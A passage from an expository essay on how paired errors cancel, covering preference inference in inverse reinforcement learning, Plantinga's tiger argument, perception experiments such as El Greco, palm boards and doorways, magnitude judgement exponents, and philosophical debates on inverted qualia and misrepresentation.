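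Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) combined acts that change probabilities with Bayesian updating and obtained a unique set of starting beliefs, but the requirements are demanding. In Drèze's version, acts and forecasts must together supply as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, and the acts must not change what the person wants in each state. Drèze thought many or most situations would not meet his conditions.

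### Planners and rewards

The economists assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption. They studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers what a person wants from what the person does. Standard methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes.

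A *policy* π specifies what the person does in each situation. A *reward function* R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how well that action serves the person's aims. A *planner* p (no longer a probability) takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill and all their biases. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy from the start, so watching the person for longer can't help.

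Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The pair closest to a false belief with a mistaken aim is the double negative. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

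(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A good chess player wants to win and chooses moves that help. Reversing both the aim and the choice of moves gives a player who wants to lose but reliably chooses the moves least likely to lose. The two players make the same move in every position. An assistant that mistook the first player for the second would try to help that player lose.

The obvious remedy, preferring the simplest compatible pair, does not reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A program for (p, R) becomes a program for (−p, −R) with two changes of sign, so their lengths are nearly equal. A small difference could still matter, because a standard way of favouring simplicity halves the probability for each extra bit of program. But there is no general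 reason for the true pair to have the shorter program, since a program that picks the action with the highest score and one that picks the lowest differ by a single comparison.

Some absurd pairs are also among the simplest. In one, the planner always returns π and the reward is zero everywhere, which describes a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another describes a perfectly rational person whose only aim is to do whatever they in fact do, with a reward of 1 for the action in π and 0 for any other. Describing either pair takes little more than describing π, and no compatible pair can be much simpler, because π can be computed from any compatible pair in one step. These results assume a programming language that expresses such steps briefly. One could invent a language that gave the true pair a one-letter name, but doing so would require already knowing which pair was true.

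Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than these absurd ones. A description of a realistic planner has to include how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, which suggests that a complete record of behaviour doesn't settle that question. The result about the double negative doesn't depend on this conjecture.

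Yet people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which the paper calls *normative assumptions*. People can't get these from observation, because any observation fits both a pair and its double negative.

In an appendix to their paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are good, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Reading the program that produced her decision could show which explanation is right, but only if the reader knows what the program's variables stand for. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards could also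 distinguish the two explanations. That test would not reveal a full double negative, which behaves the same even when it knows the cards.

Later work has mostly supplied assumptions of this kind. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics assume that people maximise expected reward, and that even then several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the remaining ambiguity. Adding Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)] to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, where Φ is any function of the state, s is the current state, s′ is the next state, β is the person's discount factor per step, and E is the expected value. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for Φ at the starting state, which no action can affect.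 An assistant that adopts the altered reward in the same environment does no harm, because it ranks policies as the person does, whereas with the double negative it would rank them in reverse.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow the person to start out making mistakes. In one version the person has "no regret", meaning that the person's average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero. In another the person settles into near-optimal behaviour with some random variation. They prove that certain methods can learn the preferences in some of these settings and that no method can in others. The assumption that people get better at achieving their own aims seems reasonable, but it is still normative. It excludes a player who wants to lose and keeps getting better at winning.

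*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers a similar ambiguity in an agent's model of the world. It examines which actions the agent might take in new conditions, across all the world models that fit its behaviour so far, without resolving the ambiguity.

### Paul and the tiger

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used mismatched beliefs and desires to argue that evolution gives us little reason to trust our minds. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he imagined Paul, a prehistoric man who meets a hungry tiger. Paul needs to run, but many combinations of belief and desire would make him run. He might want to be eaten, but run off to look for another tiger because he thinks this one is unlikely to eat him. Or he might think the tiger is a friendly cat, want to stroke it, and believe that the way to do so is to run away. Natural selection acts on what Paul does, so it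 would not eliminate him in either case.

One reply is that these combinations work only in the situation for which Plantinga designed them. If the Paul who wants to be eaten were on a ledge that no tiger could reach, he would climb down to look for a tiger more likely to eat him, whereas someone who feared tigers would stay there. If he heard that a tiger had just eaten three of his neighbours, we would expect him to set off to meet it. The Paul who wants to stroke tigers would run even from a caged one, and he would also run from kittens if his belief about how to stroke tigers extended to all cats.

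Plantinga could fix each failure by adding another false belief or odd desire, but every new kind of situation would need its own fix. If each mismatched pair had an even chance of producing the right act in a new situation, Paul would get through ten such situations about once in a thousand tries. Plantinga is right that many combinations of false belief and desire could make someone run from a tiger, but that doesn't show that such combinations are likely.

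However, the reply doesn't work against a systematic pair. Suppose Paul wants to be eaten and always swaps the chances of being eaten and of being safe. Standing still carries a 90 per cent risk of being eaten, running 20 per cent and climbing a tree 5 per cent. Paul believes the figures are 10, 80 and 95 per cent, so he climbs the tree, hoping to be eaten. On the ledge he stays put for the same reason. The swap leads him to the right choice even among acts he has never tried.

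Experience is a problem for this Paul as well. He climbs the tree expecting to be eaten and finds himself safe. If he learns from this, he will correct his beliefs, and since he still wants to be eaten, he will climb down. To go on behaving sensibly, he must also mistake being safe for being eaten every time. It is then hard to say what "being eaten" means to him.

Plantinga claims that if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to determine. His critic Draper accepted that a low probability would undermine a naturalist's trust in those faculties, but denied that the probability was low. Plantinga replied that it was. The patched Pauls give Plantinga's claim little support, because each needs a separate coincidence in every new kind of situation. The systematic Paul needs only two reversals, one of his beliefs and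 one of his desires, but he needs both, because with only one he would walk up to the tiger.

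## Distortions that cancel between seeing and reporting

Paul and his tiger are imaginary, but psychologists have also looked for cancelling distortions in real people. The standard example is the painter El Greco (1541–1614), who worked in Spain and gave his saints strangely long bodies and faces. In 1914 the ophthalmologist Germán Beritens published a book that attributed this to astigmatism, a defect in which the cornea is not perfectly spherical. He kept a lens at home that imitated the effect and, Artnet News reports, liked his guests to try it.

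Beritens's explanation overlooks that El Greco would have seen his canvas with the same distortion. Suppose he saw everything a quarter taller than it was. A face 20 centimetres long would look 25 centimetres long to him, but so would a 20-centimetre face on the canvas, so he would paint it at that length to match. If he made the painted face 25 centimetres long, it would look more than 31 centimetres long, and he would see that it was wrong. The psychologist Irvin Rock called the astigmatism theory "the El Greco fallacy" in 1966. Firestone (2013), in *On the Origin and Status of the "El Greco Fallacy"*, reviewed the history of the argument and found the usual account incomplete and partly inaccurate, though he agrees that the theory fails.

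The driver with swapped colours could still tell whether two lights matched, and the painter can tell whether a copy matches the sitter, because any distortion that affects two things equally cancels when the same eyes compare them.

### A square through a telescope

Stuart Anstis, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, tested the argument by giving a volunteer a telescope that stretched her view horizontally. According to Anstis Lab's *El Greco*, she copied a square exactly, but drew a tall rectangle when he asked her to draw a square from memory.

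Suppose the telescope made everything look a quarter wider. A square with sides of 10 centimetres would look 12.5 centimetres wide and 10 tall, and so would an accurate copy of it. But the volunteer remembered squares from before she put the telescope on, when they looked as wide as they were tall. To make a drawing look like that through the telescope, she had to make it 8 centimetres wide and 10 tall. The distortion didn't cancel because the telescope affected her view of the drawing but not her memory.

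The drawing from memory therefore shows the inverse of the distortion. This is another problem for the popular theory, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Look at Perception (Thank you, El Greco)*, that El Greco saw the world stretched vertically and painted what he saw. If he had compared his canvas with memories of normal sight, he would have painted squat figures. In a 2002 article quoted in ArtLark's *Was El Greco Astigmatic* (2022), Anstis described a version that could produce elongated figures. Spectacles that over-corrected an astigmatism could have stretched El Greco's view horizontally, so that tall, thin figures looked normal to him.

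Even that version requires memories from before the distortion. Someone with a lifelong defect has always seen squares distorted, so the distortion affects both memory and drawing, and it cancels again. Anstis's volunteer quickly moved towards this condition. Times Higher Education reported that she wore the eyepiece for two days and drew squares four times a day, and that her squares from memory gradually became accurate. Anstis concluded that an astigmatic El Greco could have painted normal proportions, and that the long figures were a matter of style.

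The adaptation result comes from one person and one shape, and it doesn't show what changed. The world may have come to look normal again through the telescope, or the volunteer may have learned that a real square looks too wide through it. Her last drawings would be square in either case.

### A doorway and a dark room

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, psychologists at Yale, saw that the painter's mistake could serve as a test. Many researchers had reported that people's thoughts, wishes and abilities change how things look to them, which is called a *top-down effect*. In one study, people looked at a doorway, some of them while holding a rod across their bodies. They then turned to a researcher, who pulled out a tape measure until they said its length matched the doorway's width. Those holding a rod stopped the tape sooner, and the researchers concluded that the rod made the doorway look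 narrower.

Firestone and Scholl (2014), in *"Top-Down" Effects Where None Should Be Found*, repeated this experiment and got the same result. They then replaced the tape measure with a second doorway, which a researcher widened or narrowed until the volunteer said it matched the first. Suppose the rod makes any doorway look 5 per cent narrower. An 80-centimetre doorway then looks 76 centimetres wide, and the volunteer stops the tape at 76. But a second 80-centimetre doorway also looks 76 centimetres wide, so the volunteer should say the two match when both are 80, and the rod should not affect the measurement.

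Volunteers with a rod still set the second doorway too narrow, so Firestone and Scholl concluded that the rod had not changed how doorways looked to them. It must have influenced something later, such as their judgement, memory or choice of answer.

Their second experiment tested a report that guilty memories make the world look darker. In the original study, volunteers recalled something ethical or unethical they had done and then rated the brightness of the room from 1 to 7. Those who recalled a misdeed gave darker ratings. Firestone and Scholl replicated this too, then replaced the seven numbers with seven grey patches and asked which one matched the room. If guilt darkened everything in view, it would darken the patches as well and leave the choice unchanged. Yet the volunteers who recalled misdeeds again chose darker matches.

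The inference depends on the distortion affecting both sides of the comparison equally. A defender of the rod effect could say that the rod narrows only an opening that a person is thinking of walking through, and that volunteers treated the second doorway as a measuring instrument. This reply is less plausible because Firestone and Scholl made the second doorway one that people could also walk through. The brightness experiment is perhaps more open to this kind of objection, because guilt might dim a whole room more than it dims a small grey patch. The test also cannot establish a change in vision, only count against one, because the disappearance of the rod's effect would have fitted either a change in vision or a bias in how people use tape measures.

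In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl extended their criticism to the whole field. They counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that reported top-down effects and claimed that none gave compelling evidence of one. Some critics objected that thought can affect perception through attention, because people choose what to attend to and attention can change how things look.

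Firestone and Scholl answer by distinguishing changes in what vision receives from changes in how it works. Somebody who wants to see darkness can close their eyes, but this tells us nothing new about the visual system. A frightened person's eyes widen and let in more light, which also changes the input. Firestone and Scholl regard shifts of attention in much the same way. The critics want to count some of those shifts as changes in perception itself, so the two sides disagree partly about what the word "perception" should cover. Adopting the critics' definition would not explain why the rod still had an effect when volunteers adjusted a second doorway.

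### Hills and hands

Firestone and Scholl also dispute a report from Dennis Proffitt's laboratory at the University of Virginia that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper. Proffitt's work on hills led to a separate argument about whether two distortions cancel when people use a hand to show how steep a hill is.

People usually describe hills as about 15 to 25 degrees steeper than they are, according to *Manual anchoring biases in slant estimation affect matches even for near surfaces* (Shaffer, McManama and Durgin, 2015). They come much closer to the true slope when they match it by tilting a *palm board*, a board on which they rest a hand that they can't see. Proffitt and his colleagues took this as evidence of two visual systems, one that produces the exaggerated slope people consciously see and another that guides their movements accurately without their awareness.

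Frank Durgin, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, and his collaborators proposed instead that two distortions partly cancel. They suggested that people have only one impression of the hill, which is exaggerated, and that a hand on a palm board also feels more steeply tilted than it is. Suppose a 5-degree hill looks like 20 degrees, and a palm board at 10 degrees feels like 20. A person who matches what they feel to what they see will set the board to 10 degrees, which is twice the real slope but much closer to it than 20.

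One way to test whether the two distortions cancel is to change one and leave the other alone. The slant of a surface within arm's reach looks much less exaggerated than the slant of a hill, so if the hand's error stays the same, people should set the palm board too low for near surfaces. In *Palm Boards Are Not Action Measures*, Durgin, Hajnal and colleagues (2010) reported that they did. For surfaces tilted from 0 to 48 degrees, the settings averaged 0.61 of the true slant, or about 18 degrees for a surface at 30. The same people were fairly accurate when they held a free hand in the air to match the surface's angle.

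Another of the five experiments traced the error to the wrist. People had a biased and unreliable sense of their hand's tilt when they bent it back at the wrist, as a palm board requires, and a better sense of it when they bent the elbow. A small change in the height of the board also changed their settings a lot. On a real hill, people tilted the palm board much less steeply than they held a free hand. If an accurate motor system controlled the hand, the free hand should have been accurate on hills too, but people held it far too steeply.

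Proffitt and Zadra (2011), in *Explicit and motoric dependent measures of geographical slant are dissociable*, rejected this account, arguing mainly that verbal estimates and palm-board settings can change independently. If both came from one exaggerated impression, anything that made the hill look steeper should raise both, but Proffitt's group had found conditions that raised the verbal estimates without changing the settings. They argued that Durgin's experiment on a hill showed the same pattern. They dismissed the experiments on near surfaces as irrelevant because those experiments used small pieces of wood and collected no verbal estimates, and they pointed out that other researchers had obtained far more accurate settings from palm boards.

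Durgin's side replied that the settings had often risen in the same proportion as the verbal estimates, but too unreliably to reach statistical significance. The variability of the settings makes this plausible. In *What do hands know about hills?* (2013), Durgin calculated from Proffitt's published data that people set the palm board to about 16 degrees for a 10-degree hill, with a standard deviation of 38 per cent, or roughly 6 degrees. A 10 per cent rise in the settings would be 1.6 degrees, which is about the standard error of the difference between two groups of 30 people, so an experimenter would usually miss it. The verbal estimates varied less in proportion to their size, so a similar proportional change in them is easier to detect.

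Durgin also combined separate measurements of the two distortions to see whether they predicted how people set the palm board for hills. Experiments with virtual hills had shown how steep a hill looks at a given slope and distance. He used verbal estimates of near surfaces to find the near surface that would look equally steep, then multiplied its slant by 0.61 to predict the setting. The predictions agreed with the palm-board settings that Proffitt's group had collected on real hills. As with Berkeley's parabola, this is much better evidence for a second error than a correct result alone.

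The case is weakest on near surfaces, where laboratories disagree about the data. Taylor-Covill and Eves (2013) found no reliable difference between palm-board settings for hills and for near surfaces, and they got accurate matches to both with a new device that pivots above the hand. They also criticised the friction in the palm board that Durgin's team had used in its first two experiments. Durgin conceded that the data from those experiments were noisier than he had realised. He then tested 58 students with a better board and a single gravel-covered surface at 32 degrees, and they set the board to 16.7 degrees on average. When he removed a stop that had held the board horizontal at the start, another 18 students set it even lower, at 12.5 degrees.

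Durgin also objected that accurate matches to hills would make the new device a good measure of how people see hills only if people saw hills accurately, which was the point in dispute. Training, the height of the board and its starting position all affect the settings, and with the board at chest height people overestimated a 20-degree hill. How accurate the hand appears on a hill therefore depends heavily on the experimenter's procedure, and a distortion that cancels in one posture may not cancel in another.

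The evidence for cancellation is better for surfaces within reach. People judge a surface tilted at about 34 degrees to be halfway between flat and upright, though the true halfway point is 45. They make a similar error when they feel the surface with a hand. A hand held at 34 degrees should then feel halfway as well, so a person can match the surface accurately while misjudging the tilt of both. Li and Durgin (2012), in *Manual Matching Of Perceived Surface Orientation Is Affected By Arm Posture*, attribute this accuracy to calibration between vision and the sense of the arm's position. The error reappears when people estimate the slant in degrees, because the number doesn't share the distortion.

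### A shifted sense of straight ahead

A similar dispute concerns the *Roelofs effect*. When a large rectangular frame appears to the left of someone in the dark, their sense of straight ahead shifts to the left, so a target inside the frame seems farther right than it is. Yet people who reach for the target immediately tend to hit it, and some researchers have again inferred that a separate, accurate system guides the hand.

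*Perception, Action, and Roelofs Effect* proposes that a single distorted system could explain why people aim accurately at a target but misreport where it is. Suppose a person's sense of straight ahead has shifted 2 degrees to the left, and the target is straight ahead. The target seems to be 2 degrees to the right, so the person aims 2 degrees to the right of what feels like straight ahead, which is where the target actually is. The same shift causes the error in seeing and the error in aiming, so they are equal in size and cancel without any learning or luck. If the person instead says where the target is, the answer is wrong by 2 degrees. The paper acknowledges that its results do not completely rule out a separate system for action.

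*The Two-Wrongs model explains perception-action dissociations for illusions* extends the explanation and describes when it should fail. In the simultaneous-tilt illusion, striped surroundings make a central patch of stripes look tilted the other way. This illusion probably arises early in vision and need not disturb a person's sense of direction, so no second error should cancel the first when the person reaches. Dyde and Milner had asked people to slide a card through a slot in the central patch, and the errors in their hand movements were about as large as those in their perception. But a two-systems account can also explain this if the distortion occurs before the systems separate, so the result doesn't decide between the accounts.

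### Numbers for weights

Psychologists often ask people to rate a sensation with a number. In doing so, psychologists may mistake a quirk in how people use numbers for a fact about how things feel. If someone lifts weights and gives each a number for how heavy it feels, the numbers usually follow a power law, with a weight of w grams getting a number close to a·wⁿ. The constant a depends only on the person's choice of units. If the exponent n is 1, doubling the weight doubles the number.

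The psychologist Fred Attneave suggested in 1962 that this exponent has two parts. The person first turns the weight into a sensation, with strength wᵏ, and then turns the sensation into a number by raising it to another power, m. The number is therefore proportional to

(wᵏ)ᵐ = wᵏᵐ,

and the experimenter observes only the product km. With k = 0.5 and m = 2, the product is 1. Such a person feels a 400-gram weight as only twice as heavy as a 100-gram weight, but calls it four times as heavy, just as a perfectly accurate person would.

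Judgements of the difference between two weights can be used to separate k from m, unlike judgements of single weights. If the person subtracts one sensation from the other before choosing a number, that number is proportional to (w₂ᵏ − w₁ᵏ)ᵐ. The subtraction comes between the two stages, so the exponents don't just multiply as they do for a single weight.

| Judgement | k = 1, m = 1 | k = 0.5, m = 2 |
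|---|---|---|
| A 100-gram weight | 100 | 100 |
| A 400-gram weight | 400 | 400 |
| Difference between 100 and 400 grams | 300 | 100 |
| Difference between 900 and 1,600 grams | 700 | 100 |

In the second column, the square roots are 10 and 20 for the lighter pair and 30 and 40 for the heavier pair. The sensations in each pair differ by 10, so the person gives both differences the same number.

Curtis, Attneave and Harrington (1968), in *A test of a two-stage model of magnitude judgment*, tried this with ten students and eight weights from 10 to 310 grams. The students pulled on tabs attached to cords that ran through a board, so they couldn't see the weights. They judged the difference within each of the 28 possible pairs five times, and then judged each single weight ten times. The researchers estimated k and m from the differences alone and compared the product with the exponent for single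 weights. (They also allowed for a constant added to every answer.)

| | Sensory exponent k | Response exponent m | Product km | Observed exponent n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten students | 0.645 | 1.141 | 0.736 | 0.746 |
| Student C.F. | 0.477 | 1.919 | 0.915 | 0.904 |
| Student L.K. | 0.494 | 0.714 | 0.353 | 0.392 |

C.F. comes close to the imagined case of exponents of 0.5 and 2. The observed exponent of 0.904 is within one standard error of 1, so an experimenter who used only single weights could not have distinguished this student from an accurate one. L.K. had nearly the same sensory exponent. On these figures, both felt a tenfold increase in weight as roughly a threefold increase in heaviness, but C.F. reported it as about eightfold and L.K. as about two-and-a-half-fold.

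The students differed about twice as much in their observed exponents as in their sensory ones, so most of the disagreement seems to have come from how they used numbers. Curtis and colleagues thought this might also explain why earlier studies found exponents of around 1.5 for weight, since those studies had no way to check how people turned sensations into numbers.

The researchers also estimated m by dividing the observed exponent n by k. The two estimates agreed closely across the ten students, with a correlation of 0.96. Both depend on the same fitted k, which makes their agreement less impressive. If the fit makes k too small, both values of m will tend to be too large. The researchers also left out four people from the preliminary trials, who had received slightly different instructions and whose values of k ranged from 0.296 to 1.002. They wrote that including these four would have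 made the data less orderly but would not have changed any important conclusion.

More seriously, people may not subtract at all. In Warren Torgerson's study of lightness, people's judgements of differences seemed to depend on ratios. If someone divides one sensation by the other, the result is (w₂ᵏ/w₁ᵏ)ᵐ = (w₂/w₁)ᵏᵐ, which depends only on the product km, so the method cannot separate k from m. Psychologists still disagreed about whether people judge ratios and differences with one operation or two when Birnbaum (1980) tested a later two-stage theory.

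Even the pattern that C.F. produced has another possible explanation. A student could feel weight in exact proportion to grams and report single weights accurately, but compare two weights by taking the square root of each sensation, subtracting, and squaring the result. This student would give every answer in the second column of the earlier table without any distortion in the sense of weight.

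## Hidden distortion or a different internal code

Further experiments might show whether the student C.F. feels weights wrongly or compares them oddly. But when two distortions cancel exactly, no experiment on behaviour can reveal them, and some philosophers conclude that no distortion existed.

On their view, it was a mistake to say that the red-green driver sees a red light as green. The driver sees it as red, but through an internal state that signals green in other people. This is like a clerk who keeps invoices in a drawer marked "Receipts" and always looks for them there, which is an unusual system but still lets the clerk find them.

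The argument for this view has two premises:

1. How a system uses an internal state fixes what that state represents.
2. When two distortions cancel exactly, every use stays the same.

The system therefore misrepresents nothing. Call R the state that red lights produce in most drivers, and G the state that green lights produce. In the red-green driver, a red light produces G, and G leads to braking, so G has the role that R has in everyone else. If a state's role determines what it represents, G represents red in this driver, and the driver represents the red light correctly.

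In *Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1996) describes a device that adds 19, 18 and 25. The units add up to 22, so the device should write 2 and carry 20. It writes 2 but carries 10, and gets 52 instead of 62. We can call it an adder that misrepresents a carry, or a "shmadder" that correctly computes something slightly different from a sum. Now suppose the device halves every carry, then doubles it in the next step. It gets 62, and every other sum right too. Its "10" may be a mistake that a second mistake cancels, or it may be this device's numeral for 20.

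### The idle wheel

In section 271 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who can't remember what the word "pain" means. He keeps applying it to different things, yet he uses it as other people do, in the usual circumstances and with the usual signs of pain. It is as if φ changed from day to day and φ⁻¹ always changed with it. Wittgenstein compared this to a wheel that turns without moving anything else, which he said is not part of the mechanism.

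He used a related image for private sensations, in which everyone has a box that only its owner can look into. Whatever is in the box, he wrote, one can "divide through" by it, and it cancels out. The umbrella agent's false beliefs also cancelled when it chose between acts. But they affected its choice between two routes with different chances of rain, so before dividing through by something, we have to know that nothing else depends on it.

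The driver's state G causes the braking, so it isn't an idle wheel either. The choice of G over R for the job seems idle, provided that it stays fixed. If the driver's colours swapped at random on some nights, the braking rule would have to swap on the same nights. Some process would have to link the two, and an engineer could look for it. Wittgenstein's image therefore supports the first premise best when the code never changes, or when the changing item leaves no physical trace.

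### Two coffee tasters

Many people think the argument leaves out *qualia*, the philosophers' word for the ways things seem to a person, such as the taste of coffee or the look of a red light. Dennett (1988) attacked the idea of qualia in *Quining Qualia* with a story about two tasters at Maxwell House, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, whose job is to keep the coffee tasting the same. Both loved the coffee when they arrived but no longer like it. Chase thinks the coffee tastes as it always did but he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn thinks his standards are the same but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee no longer tastes as it did.

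Chase describes a change in the response stage, and Sanborn describes one in the perception stage. Either could be wrong. How the coffee tastes to Chase may have changed too slowly for him to notice, and Sanborn may be misremembering how it used to taste.

Dennett accepts that tests could support one extreme or the other. If Chase can't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, we have little reason to trust his memory of coffee from six years ago. If he does very well and knows a lot about styles of coffee, his claim to sophistication is more believable. A fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue would support Sanborn's account. Dennett compares this with research on figures that make people see edges that aren't there. Many psychologists thought that a late, thought-like process produced these edges, until recordings showed cells quite early in the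 visual pathway responding to them. The recordings weren't proof that the edges were produced early, since later stages might have sent signals back to those cells.

Small, mixed changes are much harder to sort out. Suppose Chase's sense of taste has shifted a little and his standards have shifted a little less than he thinks. Everything he says or does about the coffee depends on both, so a test measures only their combined effect, just as the experimenters with weights measured only the product km. If Chase now takes longer to answer, he may be correcting for an altered taste or judging with more care. Asking him doesn't help, because his opinion about which factor changed also depends on both. He can be sure only that he used to like the coffee and now doesn't.

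Dennett's hardest case is an exactly cancelling pair. A surgeon crosses the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase gradually adapts until he passes every test and says that sugar is sweet. Suppose that physiologists find out exactly how he did it, and that the change lies in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Two stories still fit:

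- The comparison happens before he experiences the taste, so sugar tastes to him as it did before the operation.
- The comparison happens after he experiences the taste, so sugar still tastes salty, but his memories of sweetness have changed to match.

Here the physiologists have found the compensation, but they can't find out whether the experience comes before or after it. Chase can't tell them, because he would say the same thing in either case.

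Dennett concludes that there are no qualia of the traditional sort, which people are supposed to know directly and infallibly, or nearly so. His argument is strong against qualia defined that way, but it doesn't show that the two stories describe the same experience. Someone who gives up the claim to such knowledge can still say that sugar either does or doesn't taste salty to Chase, and that nobody, including Chase, can tell which.

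Dennett responds by questioning whether a taste exists apart from a person's reactions to it. Experienced beer drinkers say that if beer still tasted as it did at the first sip, they would never have kept drinking it. Chase's wife similarly tells him that adding dislike changes the experience. If she is right, we can't hold the taste fixed and vary the reaction, so there is no clear boundary between the perception stage and the response stage, at least for tastes.

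Dennett also mentions people who adapt within days to wearing spectacles that turn the world upside down. He sees no reason to think there must be an answer to whether they have turned their visual field back or turned the rest of their mind over to match, though there would be an answer to where in the brain the adjustment took place.

### The inverted spectrum

John Locke suggested in 1689 that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. The difference would stay hidden, because each man would tell the flowers apart and name them correctly. In the passage, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Locke added that such a difference would not make either man's ideas false.

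Modern philosophers have used cases like Locke's against *functionalism*, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in connecting inputs, outputs and other mental states. If two people could see different colours even though their mental states played all the same roles, the theory would leave something out.

*Intrasubjective/intersubjective* (Shoemaker, 2010) describes one way to make such a case believable, starting with a single person. Suppose you wake up one morning and grass looks red and tomatoes look green, though you can still tell all the same colours apart. Over time you learn to call the grass "green" again, while still remembering how it used to look. Then you lose that memory, and you behave like anyone else who has forgotten how things once looked. If that could happen to you, it seems that someone else could be in the same condition from birth.

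The weak step is the loss of memory. Once you forget how grass used to look, it may have gone back to looking that way. As with Chase, neither your testimony nor an account of the mechanism seems able to rule this out. Even if the grass still looks red to you, it doesn't follow that you see it wrongly. *inversion against intentionalism* points out that anyone who thinks neither of Locke's men misrepresents the flowers should say the same about a person who has adapted and forgotten.

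The range of colours humans see also makes an undetected inversion difficult. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. Someone who saw yellow as blue and blue as yellow, but was otherwise normal, would say that the most vivid "blue" was lighter than the most vivid "yellow", and a psychologist would notice. People can also distinguish more shades between red and blue than between yellow and green. Shoemaker avoided the problem by considering people who see only black, white and grey, and the philosopher Ned Block by imagining creatures whose colours are more symmetrical than ours. Hilbert and Kalderon reply that every possible range of colours must be asymmetrical in some way.

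Yet the formula for exact cancellation shows how to hide even a lopsided inversion. The process that compares colours is another consumer, so it could apply φ⁻¹ too. The inverted person would then judge the lighter-looking of two colours to be the darker. But how the colours look would then no longer guide any judgement about how they look, which makes it harder to believe that they look that way.

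In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) tried to avoid the problems with memory by changing the world instead of the person. On Inverted Earth the sky is yellow and the grass is red, and the people use "blue" to mean yellow and "red" to mean green. Somebody takes you there and gives you lenses that invert colours. The yellow sky looks blue to you, so you call it "blue", and the locals agree. The lenses cancel the inversion in the world, so you notice no change and have nothing to relearn or forget.

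When you arrive, you wrongly believe that the sky is blue in the Earthly sense. Block thinks that after enough time, perhaps fifty years, your words and thoughts will mean what the locals' do. Your belief will then be true, though the sky still looks as it did at home. He concludes that what an experience represents can change while its felt quality stays the same.

A defender of the opposite view could reply that the felt quality changes too. According to the lecture notes *inverted earth* (2009), the philosopher Michael Tye saw a difficulty with this reply. The change in what you represent is presumably gradual, but it is hard to imagine that you would not notice a gradual change from a blue look to a yellow one.

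Inverted Earth is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that use settles everything about experience. But Block accepts the first premise, or something close to it, about what thoughts represent. His traveller stops being wrong about the sky because the traveller now uses the same state in different surroundings. If the driver is like the settled traveller, red lights may look to the driver the way green lights look to others, and the driver may still be right about their colour.

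These cases also depend on how far we trust our imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that the same kind of intuition makes thinking rocks seem possible, and a functionalist will deny that possibility too.

### A trout that aims low

Cummins rejects the first premise. Light bends at the surface of water, so to a trout just under the surface, an insect 30 degrees above the horizontal appears about 49 degrees above it. Cummins supposes that the trout's jumping routine compensates for this. If such a trout saw the insect's true position, it would aim too low and go hungry. Cummins takes this to show that a correct representation can be harmful and an incorrect one useful, and that we therefore shouldn't define correctness by success.

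A use theorist can reply that the trout represents the insect correctly. The state we label "49 degrees" leads to a jump at 30 degrees, so for jumping it means 30. Cummins anticipates this kind of reply in an example about a chess computer. The computer considers a move, constructs a representation of the wrong position, and gives away a draw. But perhaps the position only looks wrong to us because the computer is playing a slightly different game, "schess", and playing it well. Cummins argues that if use fixes meaning, any evidence that a system has misrepresented something is better evidence that we have misinterpreted the system, and there can be no errors of representation.

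He compares this approach to a simplified theory of valence in chemistry, which assigns each element a number so that the numbers in any compound add up to zero. Multiplying every number by the same constant changes nothing, so the numbers summarise which elements combine but don't explain why. On a use theory, he says, what a state represents only summarises what the state does, and can't explain behaviour.

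Some philosophers accept that result. In *Conceptual Flux*, Perlman argues that no naturalistic theory leaves room for misrepresentation, and that what we call discovering an error is dropping one concept and adopting another. Cummins objects that we need a notion of misrepresentation to distinguish bad information from bad reasoning. Given false facts, Sherlock Holmes will accuse the wrong person even though his reasoning is flawless.

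This is a good argument for keeping the notion of error, but Holmes has a failure that needs explaining, and the trout doesn't. The case for calling the trout wrong is stronger if the trout uses the same state for another purpose. Suppose it also chases larvae under water, where light doesn't bend on its way to the eye. A larva that appears at 49 degrees is at 49 degrees, and the trout swims straight at it. It is simpler to say that the state means 49 degrees throughout and that jumping includes a correction than to say that the state means 49 degrees for swimming and 30 for jumping. This reason wouldn't apply if the trout ate only flying insects.

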